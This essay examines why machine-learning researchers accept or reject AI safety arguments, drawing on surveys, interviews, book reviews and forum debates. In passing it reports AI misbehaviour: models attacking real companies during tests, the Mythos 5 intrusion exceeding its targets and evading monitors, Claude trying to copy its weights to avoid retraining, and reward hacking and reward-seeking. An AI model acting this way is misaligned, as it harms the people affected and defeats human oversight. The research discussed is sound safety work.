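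More recent forecasts have also quickly become outdated. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 33% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test, by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change, so later scores could be lower, but the experts had expected slower progress.

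An engineer who still cites 2047 or 2116 as what researchers believe is relying on forecasts whose nearer-term predictions have failed badly. Even surveys from 2026 need to be cited with a full date. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which gives the panel's new estimates of when AGI will arrive, came out on June 2, months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

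It is much less clear how opinions about extinction have changed. Researchers who expect powerful AI sooner do not necessarily expect it to be more dangerous. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, but the median estimates of extinction risk stayed the same, and the average estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The hacking incidents of 2026 may have increased some researchers' worry, while another year of rapid progress without a catastrophe may have reassured others. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

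Experts in 2026 also had more immediate worries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* lists disruption to jobs, the decline of democracy and AI companies' power over their regulators among respondents' top concerns. Someone could share these concerns whether they thought the chance of extinction was high or low.

Answers about safety research have become dated for a different reason. AI Impacts asked whether it should have more priority than it had at the time. Companies and governments pay more attention to it now than in 2023, so a researcher whose opinion has not changed might have answered "more" then and "about the same" today.

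## Why technical readers reject or accept safety arguments

Engineers may reject a warning about AI because they found a mistake in it, dislike its style, distrust its author, are new to the idea, have a career to protect, or disagree for good reasons. A few small studies have looked at what puts technical readers off, and the complaints they recorded were mostly about speculation and missing evidence, not factual errors. But none of these studies compared reactions to an accurate text with reactions to an inaccurate one, so they can't show how much harm an error does.

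### Eight introductions to AI safety

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) describes a pilot study of 28 randomly selected researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. Each participant read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table shows how the introductions ranked overall.

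| Place | Introduction | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "More is Different for AI" (first four posts) | Jacob Steinhardt, machine-learning researcher |
| 2 | "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (talk) | Vael Gates, who ran the study with Collin Burns |
| 3 | "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | Sam Bowman, language-processing researcher |
| 4 | "Frequent arguments about alignment" | John Schulman, co-founder of OpenAI |
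| 5 | "Of Myths and Moonshine" | Stuart Russell, computer scientist |
| 6 | "Current work in AI Alignment" (talk) | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher |
| 7 | "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | Ajeya Cotra, analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy |
| 8 | "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (talk) | Joe Carlsmith, philosopher |

Participants liked Steinhardt's posts most, agreed with them most and found them the most informative. They liked Carlsmith's talk least and found it the least informative, and it tied with Cotra's essay for the lowest agreement. Participants found Cotra's essay about as informative as Schulman's and Russell's but agreed with it less, so they seem to have learned from it without being persuaded.

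In written comments, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or extinction, and wanted authors to be "realistic" and not "speculative". Gates and Burns do not list factual mistakes among the recurring complaints. They admired the three lowest-ranked pieces, but concluded that the safety community's favourite texts may not suit machine-learning researchers, who might respond better to short technical introductions and lists of problems they could start on immediately.

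The ranking is a poor guide to what persuades people, because Gates and Burns did not ask whether anyone had changed their mind. An article that never mentioned existential risk could have ranked first. Steinhardt's posts argue mainly that AI systems change qualitatively as they grow, and barely argue for existential risk, so a researcher could agree with all of them without becoming worried.

Gates's talk dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout and still came second, so the subject alone cannot explain the low scores of Cotra and Carlsmith. The talk reported what other machine-learning researchers thought about the arguments, which may have made it seem less speculative. Its score may also have been inflated, because participants knew that Gates was running the study and had not yet paid them.

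Participants could also see who had written each piece. Readers of the study suspected that people call an argument "speculative" when it comes from a stranger and "deep" when it comes from a respected colleague, and one suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped. Reputation doesn't fully explain the ranking, since Russell co-wrote the best-known textbook on AI and his piece came fifth. But without the swap, nobody can separate the effect of the author's name from the effect of the text.

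The same people rated every piece in a fixed order, beginning with Russell and Bowman, so the early pieces may have affected how they rated later ones. Small differences in the ranking may also be due to chance. Steinhardt's average liking score was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2, and one reader calculated that equal true averages would produce a gap at least that large 29% of the time. That calculation treated the two sets of ratings as coming from different people, so comparing each person's two ratings might have given a clearer answer.

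Another reader objected that Gates and Burns seemed to assume the arguments were sound and to ask only how to present them. Many of the researchers appeared to know the basic case and to reject it for reasons they had not spelled out. The reader thought safety advocates should learn those reasons before changing how they present the arguments.

### Engineering and philosophy

In the posts that topped the ranking, Steinhardt offers an explanation of why such texts divide people. People who take what he calls the engineering approach start from existing machine-learning systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor now but likely to get worse. Those who take the philosophy approach start from the most advanced systems imaginable and work backwards, and are willing to use thought experiments such as the "paperclip maximiser", a machine that destroys everything of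 value because its only goal is to make paperclips.

Engineers and philosophers can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. An engineer may worry about systems with the wrong objectives after seeing what social media algorithms recommend, while a philosopher may worry because of an abstract argument about goals. They can also disagree about which problems will last. Engineers typically worry about failures like a self-driving car mishandling unfamiliar conditions, but a philosopher may expect more data to fix them. The philosopher worries more about situations in which people could not supply the right data even in principle.

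Steinhardt says that people firmly committed to engineering tend to see philosophy as confused and ungrounded, while those committed to philosophy tend to see most engineering work as irrelevant to long-term safety. He began on the engineering side and moved towards the middle. Machine-learning systems have repeatedly gained unexpected abilities as they grew, so an engineer who takes that history seriously should expect future systems to fail in ways no current system does. Thought experiments are one of the few ways to look for these failures in advance. But he also thinks philosophers underrate data, because findings about current systems often carry over to later ones surprisingly well.

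A reader of *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, a post in Steinhardt's series, pointed out that all of the post's evidence for sudden changes came from engineering, and asked whether philosophers had ever predicted such changes better. Steinhardt replied that he did not consider either approach inferior. He estimated that machine-learning researchers usually relied on 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy to make predictions, and said he would prefer a split closer to half and half.

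A thought experiment is not a technical inaccuracy as long as its author presents it as one, but an engineer may dismiss it in the same tone as a false claim about AlphaZero. More careful fact-checking will not satisfy a reader who objects to thought experiments altogether. Better evidence might, and advocates had much more of it by late 2026, including logs of models attacking real companies, than they had when Steinhardt was writing in 2022.

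### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey by Severin Field that looked for the beliefs behind expert disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists.

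| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far off to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools with no goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
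| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off a badly behaved AI | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

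Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to try to preserve themselves and thought technical researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously.

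The groups were closer on some questions than these labels suggest. Academics and industry researchers were only slightly less likely than safety researchers to expect a drive for self-preservation. The big difference was over the off switch, which suggests that many academics and industry researchers could imagine a system resisting shutdown but expected people to be able to turn it off anyway.

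Forty-three percent of participants agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated, and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. If precise claims can win over any sceptics, these people are probably the most likely to be persuaded.

Safety researchers made up about a tenth of the sample, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that Field was attending. The safety researchers' averages all match multiples of one-seventh after rounding, and the industry averages all match multiples of one-fourteenth, so the groups probably had seven and fourteen people. With groups this small, only the largest differences in the table deserve much confidence.

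### Unfamiliar ideas

Field argues that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among people who knew a lot about "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought an AI could always be turned off, compared with 41% of the others. People also tended to be more concerned if they were familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on.

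However, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Some of the correlation may come from the safety researchers, who knew the terms because of their jobs.

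People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of the participants expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation, the best-known example of instrumental convergence, but far fewer knew that term well.

The survey's abstract misreports that last figure, stating that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the remaining 16% must have known a little, and at least 37% had heard of it. The mistake makes machine-learning researchers look more ignorant than they are, which could easily annoy the people Field hopes to reach. The correct figures still support the claim that most of the experts did not know the concept well.

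The unfamiliarity was mutual, as the safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about empirical machine learning, especially harder subjects such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. An engineer might take this as a sign that people who warn about AI do not understand it. But a handful of fellows from one programme is very weak evidence for that, and the researchers could be right about the future of AI without knowing every statistical method.

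### A reading experiment

Field also randomly gave each participant one of four passages to test whether a short text could change people's opinions. One came from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which Gates and Burns had also used in their study. Another came from Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is largely about technologies other than AI. The third came from "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future. The comparison was a *Wired* article on preventing the misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

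Participants rated the nine statements again after reading the passages. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the passages had similar effects. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. Only 87 people completed the second rating, about 22 per passage, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between two passages. Field suggests that people were defending their established worldviews. They may also have reasonably decided that a few paragraphs weren't enough to change their minds.

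One participant complained that the passage offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another compared its forecasts, based on tenfold improvements over a number of years, with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's habit of counting transistors until they matched the neurons in a brain. A third wrote, "They extrapolate naively from a graph", and argued that extrapolating Moore's law the same way would eventually imply impossibly small transistors.

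These critics object to the inferences drawn from the graph and don't dispute its data points. The third critic was right that a trend can run into a physical limit, but went too far in saying that nobody can use trends to predict the future. Transistors kept shrinking for decades, and engineers who planned for it did well. A useful reply to such a reader would cover what is driving the trend, what could stop it and how long it has held.

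Participants disagreed just as sharply over the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. Some named the belief that AI would try to destroy humanity, and others the belief that people could simply turn AI off. Several thought that unethical companies or a slow build-up of social harm deserved more attention than rogue AI.

### What researchers said in conversation

Gates had already explored these disagreements in 97 interviews with AI researchers in February and March 2022. Nearly all of the researchers were chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. The first argument Gates put to them was that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation. The second was that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being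 shut down, and 55 of 91 accepted that.

Sceptics gave reasons an engineer might give about any product. Some expected ordinary development to solve the problem, or thought perfect alignment was unnecessary. Others thought designers would choose safer objectives, or that testing would expose faults before anyone used the system. The 2026 intrusions make testing look less reassuring, since models attacked real companies during tests. Seventeen interviewees worried more about people misusing AI, and eleven thought humanity faced greater dangers than AI.

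The interviews are also evidence against unfamiliarity as the main reason people reject safety arguments. Thirty of the 55 people who accepted the first argument had not heard of AI alignment before. Interviewees who had heard of it were only slightly more likely to accept the argument. Whether they expected advanced AI at all made more difference, and those who thought it would never happen were less likely to accept either argument.

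Conversation may change more minds than reading does. Five or six months after talking with Gates, 51% of the interviewees reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work as a result. But people often tell a friendly interviewer what the interviewer hopes to hear, and Gates had no comparison group. Gates also tended to skip some questions with people who seemed frustrated, and the assistant who classified most of the answers knew what the study was about.

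In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates credits the interviews' success partly to a friendly manner, reasonable knowledge of AI and "status markers", such as a research post at Stanford. If that is right, researchers might have been less receptive to the same arguments from an interviewer with less knowledge or status.

### Standing and careers

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes conversations Marius Hobbhahn had with between 100 and 200 academics while he was a student in Germany. He found that most were more open to the subject than he had expected. They took him less seriously when he began with extinction, and showed more interest when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to understand what happens inside a neural network. They also paid more attention to papers than to blog posts, even when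 the papers had not yet been reviewed.

Senior academics were the quickest to dismiss Hobbhahn, though he had spoken with only a handful of professors. He suggested that they had built their reputations on other work, had little reason to defer to a student, and had seen many waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. Those past disappointments were a sensible reason for doubt, but they would have misled anyone who relied on them in 2022. Hobbhahn also had the impression that academics took safety seriously if they expected AI to transform the world soon, which fits what Gates found.

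Career concerns seem to affect what researchers do more than what they believe. Doctoral students need publications, and Hobbhahn found that people who agreed with him about the danger still rarely changed their research. In Gates's interviews, more than half of the participants accepted each argument, but only 13 of the 55 who discussed working on alignment were potentially interested. The others often said that it was somebody else's problem or that it didn't suit their skills. An advocate who measures success by how many people change jobs will therefore underestimate how many were persuaded.

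The safety community's reputation also put people off. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics considered alignment "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies how neural networks work, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". People who are this suspicious may discount an accurate claim before checking it.

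Hobbhahn made a technical error of his own when he claimed that language models already had access to millions of machines and permission to act on them. When a reader asked for a source, he cited a company building software of that kind and an OpenAI model that could browse the web, then conceded that the claim was "probably an overstatement". Neither he nor the reader suggested that any of the academics had noticed. The exchange shows how easily an error can survive in a pitch that many technical people have heard, since listeners with doubts may say nothing.

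### Reviews of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

A book gives technical readers much more to check than a conversation does. In "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that companies are on course to build an AI far more intelligent than people, that nobody knows how to control what it would want, and that it would kill everyone. Three technically informed reviews dispute much of this, but none bases its objections on a factual mistake in the book.

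Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* accepts that superhuman AI may arrive fairly soon and that its makers may not be able to shape its goals precisely, but rejects the inference that superhuman intelligence would give an AI power. The book it reviews compares AI to a living thing that engineers grow without understanding. The review uses this comparison against the book's conclusion, arguing that if some systems are too complex for anyone to predict, an AI should also struggle to predict biology, wars and elections. It would have to run experiments, which take time and often fail.

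The review also objects to the book's use of chess. Both players can see the whole board and start with equal forces, so a small advantage in skill can decide the game. An AI trying to seize power would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. A person facing a chess program can also copy moves from a second computer running the same program, and Understanding AI similarly expects people to use rival AI systems for protection. That would help only if the rivals were about as capable and stayed on the human side, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

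In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) argues that nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, or what will happen before the first superhuman system. The book Kraus is responding to argues that evolution gave people desires no designer would have predicted. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could stop the process, test the results and make changes.

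Kraus also criticises the book's story of Sable, an AI capable of solving the Riemann hypothesis. He found it implausible that its makers would carry out no real safety tests and that nobody would suspect an AI of causing the cyberattacks and plague that follow. Events in 2026 have mostly supported his view. By the end of the year, the leading companies were testing their models extensively, and the public was well aware that AI could carry out cyberattacks. But he also hoped that cheap language models could monitor more powerful ones for signs of malice, and the monitors that Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 intrusion would have missed it.

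Of the three, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has done safety research at OpenAI, most clearly belongs to the engineering audience. In a blog post named after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he doubts that an AI's goals are independent of its abilities and suspects that practical obstacles would slow the book's self-replicating nanotechnology. Yet he thinks a reader who agrees with only a quarter of the book will probably finish it convinced, as he is, that governments should be more cautious about AI.

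Around 2008, Aaronson and most of his colleagues thought Yudkowsky's worries were comically premature because the AI of the time was so primitive. He says he became more receptive because of AI's progress and the quality of the writing. His case suggests that a technical reader can reject important steps in an argument and still accept much of its practical conclusion.

Three reviews are a small sample, and other reviewers may have checked the book's facts more closely. These three mainly examined whether its conclusions followed, so correcting every date and figure would not answer their objections.

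### Comments and forums

Aaronson wrongly wrote in his own post that Claude, ChatGPT, AlphaZero and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, had all learned from humanity's collective output. A commenter called Ted pointed out that AlphaZero had learned only from its own games and AlphaFold from chemical data. Ted apologised for nitpicking, and Aaronson thanked him and changed the sentence. Neither treated the mistake as a reason to doubt the book or the post.

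Other commenters were much more critical, but about different things. One wanted people to worry about present-day AI instead of "futuristic" takeovers. Another argued that every story of an AI apocalypse eventually depends on the AI having powers indistinguishable from magic, and that nobody should base policy on what a person can imagine.

Forum threads about safety arguments, such as those on Hacker News or Reddit, are poor evidence about engineers in general, because the people who comment are unusually interested and often already know the author. Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of how programmers respond to safety arguments in these threads. A good study would select threads by a rule fixed in advance and have at least two people classify each objection independently. It could then compare reactions to accurate and inaccurate claims, though it would still miss readers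 who noticed an error and left without commenting.

### Where errors could matter

Technical readers have rarely cited factual errors as a reason for their doubts, but this is limited evidence that errors don't matter, because the researchers were testing other things. Gates presented the arguments in person and could answer questions, so the interviewees may have had few factual claims to object to. Field took the nine statements in the survey from common objections in 42 of those interviews, and none of them concerns the accuracy of what advocates say. The best hint that errors matter is the 2023 survey in which a small majority of AI researchers blamed concerns about future AI largely on misunderstandings of AI research, although they were not asked whose misunderstandings they meant.

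Errors might also lead to other complaints. An engineer who notices that an essay describes AlphaZero wrongly may decide that the whole essay is "speculative" and give that as the reason for rejecting it. A reader who dislikes the conclusion could equally search for mistakes to justify rejecting it. Either reader would report both scepticism and an error, so asking people for their reasons cannot settle which came first.

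The best-supported explanation so far is that technical readers reject safety arguments because they disagree with the substance. This disagreement appears in the interviews, survey comments and reviews, and the objections are specific enough to answer. The advocate's style and standing probably matter too, but nobody has varied either while keeping the argument the same.

### An experiment on errors

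An experiment could measure the effect of an error by giving each of a group of machine-learning researchers one of two versions of a short essay, chosen at random. The essay argues that governments should inspect AI laboratories. In one version the author correctly writes that DeepMind trained separate AlphaZero programs for chess, shogi and Go, while in the other the author writes that a single program learned all three games. The versions are otherwise identical.

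In a second pair of essays, the inspection argument would depend on the same fact, which the first pair mentions only in passing. Comparing the pairs would separate the effect of losing trust in the author from the effect of losing a premise. All readers would then say whether they supported inspections, how far they trusted another claim in the essay that they could not check, and how speculative they found it. The researcher would wait until the end to ask whether they had noticed a mistake, and would then correct it.

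The analysis would have to include everyone, whether or not they noticed. Experts and hostile readers are more likely to catch an error, so comparing only those who caught it with the readers of the accurate essay would mix the effect of the error with the effect of being an expert or hostile. But including everyone dilutes the result, and the experiment needs more people to make up for it. The usual approximation for the number in each group is:

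n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)²

Here d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level. If everyone noticed the error and trust fell by half a standard deviation, 63 readers per group would be enough. If only 30% noticed, the average fall would be 0.15 standard deviations, and each group would need about 700. The four groups together would need about 2,800 researchers, roughly as many as answered the largest survey by AI Impacts. At that survey's 15% response rate, the experimenter would have to invite nearly 19,000.

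Some readers should get an essay arguing against inspections, with the same error about AlphaZero in half the copies. If sceptics of AI risk forgave the error in that essay but penalised it in the essay for inspections, then how much an error counts with them would depend on their prior opinions.

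## Correcting errors, and the case for blunt warnings

When a commenter told Aaronson that he was wrong about AlphaZero, Aaronson thanked them and changed the sentence. Exchanges like this are common on LessWrong, a web forum where many safety advocates publish. Writers there often state how sure they are and what they don't know. Zvi Mowshowitz began *On AGI Ruin*, his 2022 response to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, by warning that he did not work in AI safety, lacked technical knowledge and would be wrong "in many ways".

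His note also shows a drawback of this precision norm. Mowshowitz had planned not to write the essay, partly for fear of "making stupid errors", and changed his mind after anonymous sponsors paid for his time. The same fear may keep other people with something useful to say from speaking up.

### The word "reward"

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning, thinks some of the safety community's favourite words lead people to assume conclusions without arguing for them. In *Dreams of AI alignment* he objects that "reward" suggests something the program wants, and that "agent" suggests a program with a will of its own, when often it means only that somebody trained the program by reinforcement learning.

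One passage he criticizes is in *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book on AI risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically creates "a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". He argued that as such a system became more intelligent, it would tend to seize control of the signal, a behavior called wireheading.

The mathematics of a simple training method shows why Turner objects. After the system takes an action, a, the method changes each weight, θ, by this amount:

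Δθ = α × R × (d log P(a) / dθ)

Here α is a fixed step size, R is the reward, and the last factor measures how strongly the weight affects the probability of that action. Suppose a cleaning robot has a single weight, θ, and picks up litter with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−θ). If θ starts at 0, the probability is 50% and the last factor is 0.5. The robot picks up litter, and its trainer presses a button that gives a reward of 1. With α set to 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of picking up litter next time rises to 62%. A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 73%, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 50%.

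The reward only sets the size of the change. The robot never receives the number, and training has made it more likely to pick up litter, not to look for rewards. Turner therefore suggested calling the reward a "cognition-updater". A robot that later found out about the trainer's button might have no reason to press it.

Turner is right that reinforcement learning does not produce reward-seekers by definition. But the equation for a single update cannot show what a large network will learn from millions of them. Christiano replied that a system that understands its situation well could score higher by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so training would tend to favour reward-seeking. Gwern pointed to AlphaZero, whose tree search looks for moves that lead to a win under the rules of the game, even if they sacrifice pieces. Turner answered that most of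 the program's strength comes from what its network has learned, not from searching on the reward directly. Other alignment researchers said they had understood the distinction between being trained with reward and seeking it for years.

Turner has since corrected part of his argument. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he admits he assumed in 2022 that a system would have learned nothing about reward early in its training. A language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts that the model already produces. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doubts that it will arise spontaneously.

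Turner also argues that "reward hacking" covers two different things. A model may tamper with its score, or it may find an unintended way to earn a score, for example by writing the expected answers to a test into its program. He says nearly all known cases are of the second kind. When Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards tampering, the model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

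One reader doubted that the distinction mattered much in practice, since a model that cheats is a problem either way. The reader often said that AI models learn to "get reward", meaning they learn to do whatever would score higher under an untampered reward function, but was willing to use another phrase if it was as short and natural. Turner's own replacements are not always short or natural. For example, he has proposed replacing "optimal" with "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations".

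Precision can also make a claim less striking. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* restates Turner's thesis more narrowly, and its author found the new version more obviously true but less interesting. Careful readers can also disagree about whether a word choice is harmful. One commenter on *Dreams of AI alignment* thought that Cotra's argument about how AI might turn against people depended heavily on the word "reward", while another thought she had used it with reasonable care.

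Newer evidence makes the old worry harder to dismiss. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that several leading models have reasoned during training about what their grader would reward, without special prompting. The paper defines a "reward-seeker" as a model that targets the grader's judgements instead of the behaviour its designers intended. Such a model might never tamper with its score but could still learn to look good at the expense of doing good work.

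### "AGI Ruin" four years later

In spring 2026 a LessWrong user compared the 43 points in Yudkowsky's list "AGI Ruin" with four years of progress. The reviewer, who is not an alignment researcher, still agreed with most of them, but concluded that the predictions in Christiano's 2022 reply had matched events better than Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky argued that useful abilities readily carry over to dangerous tasks, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. The reviewer judged this wrong in the sense that matters. AI companies spend billions of dollars training models for particular skills, and the models improve much faster at those skills than at others. Several readers objected that programming, one of the skills the companies train hardest, is itself dangerous because it speeds up AI research. They also argued that each generation of models improves at almost everything.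 Another reader leaned towards the reviewer's view, because the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o1 and o3 models had not seemed to carry over much to other tasks. The companies could probably settle much of this argument by publishing the relevant measurements, but they rarely do.

The reviewer also rejected Yudkowsky's claim that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's actions in some field, the AI must be much weaker than people in that field. AI models were already far better than the reviewer at finding security flaws, yet the reviewer could understand everything they did if they explained it. A reader replied that Yudkowsky meant world-changing plans, such as a design for new nanotechnology, that people might need months or years to check. Anthropic's AES result falls between these cases, since its researchers could check the model's attack but needed much longer to do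 so than the model took to find it.

The reviewer backed down on a third point. Yudkowsky had written that nobody knew how to make an AI care about things in the world rather than the data from its sensors. The reviewer had compared this to dismissing language models as mere predictors of the next word. After a reader explained the point, the reviewer admitted arguing against a straw man and promised to remove the section.

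Readers also got the reviewer to narrow a claim about other forecasters. The reviewer had written that Yudkowsky was "surrounded by" people who had predicted the course of AI quite precisely. One reader objected that this meant Christiano, who had also made some wrong predictions. Another said that several people had shared Christiano's view at the time. The reviewer changed the phrase to "some of the people" Yudkowsky argues with. The new wording is less dramatic and easier to defend.

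The reviewer's broadest complaint was that the argument in "AGI Ruin" relies heavily on adjectives such as "sufficiently powerful". If a prediction applies only to "powerful" systems, its author can always say that today's systems are not powerful enough to test it. Defenders answered that a series of small upgrades might look harmless until one of them produced a system capable of taking over. That may be true, but then engineers have no way to find out whether Yudkowsky is wrong before it is too late.

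Some of the review soon became outdated too. It said that models followed amended instructions without resisting, and that the classic failures of control were not appearing in practice. In Anthropic's later replays of the Mythos 5 intrusion, the model often went beyond the named targets even after a reminder to stay within them. It was not following its instructions reliably, though it may not have been resisting correction.

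### What safety experts regretted

McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, asked 17 safety experts whether their movement had made any big mistakes. The most common complaint, from nine of them, was that it relied too much on abstract arguments. Eight thought it was too insular, and six wanted it to communicate better with the wider world. These counts are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. The sample also had an important gap, as nobody from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, though many interviewees criticised it.

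Like the machine-learning researchers who read introductions to AI safety, these insiders complained more about speculation than about factual errors. Hubinger defended the older theoretical work, arguing that there had been no highly capable general models to experiment on. False statements about particular AI systems were not a main theme. The closest example came from Turner, who told McLean that Bostrom was "entirely mistaken" to treat wireheading as inherent in reinforcement learning.

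The experts disagreed about blunt language. Four thought some advocates pushed views that were too extreme or strange. Krueger thought the movement was too afraid of phrases like "AI might take over", which get attention and state the concern clearly. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, recommended describing AI in more human terms because such stories spread well, which is nearly the opposite of Turner's advice.

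### The charge of crying wolf

At *The New York Times*' DealBook Summit in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Critics often make this charge, but they usually describe the warnings as more definite than they were.

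| Who gave the warning | What they warned of | Date or condition | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Misuse of GPT-2, for example to spread misinformation | None; OpenAI delayed the full release to study the risk | No disaster, but OpenAI had not predicted one |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist, 2023 | AI that is smarter than people | Within 5 to 20 years | The period ends in 2043 |
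| Yudkowsky in *Time*, 2023 | The death of everyone on Earth | If somebody builds superhuman AI under present conditions | Untested |
| The Future Society, a policy group, 2023 | Existential risk from models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁶ calculations | If the models are seriously misaligned | Models in this range were already in public use |

An advocate who examined the charge around that time found five prominent versions of it, none of which cited a failed prediction of catastrophe. The advocate then asked on Twitter for examples and received none that were both specific and disproved. But fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many were sympathetic to AI safety. One person replied that Stop AI had once demanded the deletion of every model trained with more than 10²³ calculations, but the advocate could not confirm this.

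The investor Sarah Guo made the charge more broadly at the same summit, saying that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity "the end of the world". The advocate found Victorian doctors who worried that rail travel caused madness, and New Yorkers who feared overhead wires after a series of fatal accidents, but nobody who thought either technology would end the world.

Some criticism of safety advocates is still fair. Low thresholds like The Future Society's imply that models people already use may be extremely dangerous, even if nobody predicts a disaster on a given date. The 2023 warnings about chatbots and biological weapons also concerned existing models, and advocates raised them without adequate evidence, since the studies behind them had no comparison group.

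Some advocates also exaggerate other people's findings. In a 2024 study, researchers told Anthropic's Claude that they would retrain it to behave in ways it normally refused to, and in some runs it tried to copy its weights elsewhere. A Twitter account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes posted that Anthropic had caught Claude trying to steal its own weights, and that readers and everyone they loved "might be dead soon". A researcher on the study complained that the post implied the model had tried to escape in the wild. One reader replied that the post had mostly quoted the researcher and had not said this. Another compared the post to drugging a man to make him aggressive and then reporting only that he had attacked someone. The second reader identified the real fault, which was that the post left out the conditions that led Claude to act this way.

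A run of harmless releases counts most heavily against warnings that gave a high probability of catastrophe. Suppose an advocate gives each new generation of models a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If that is correct, there is a 74% chance that six generations in a row will be safe (0.95⁶), so a safe run is only weak evidence against the estimate. If another advocate puts the chance at 50%, six safe generations should happen less than 2% of the time, so the same run is strong evidence that this estimate was too high.

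A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Programmers spent years correcting the date fields in old software before January 1, 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided that the "millennium bug" had been a panic. Safety advocates would need evidence to claim a similar success, and nobody has shown that they have prevented an AI catastrophe. The advocate who investigated the charge that the safety community had cried wolf said it would be fair if no AI capable of overpowering humanity appeared within ten years.

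### Why speak bluntly

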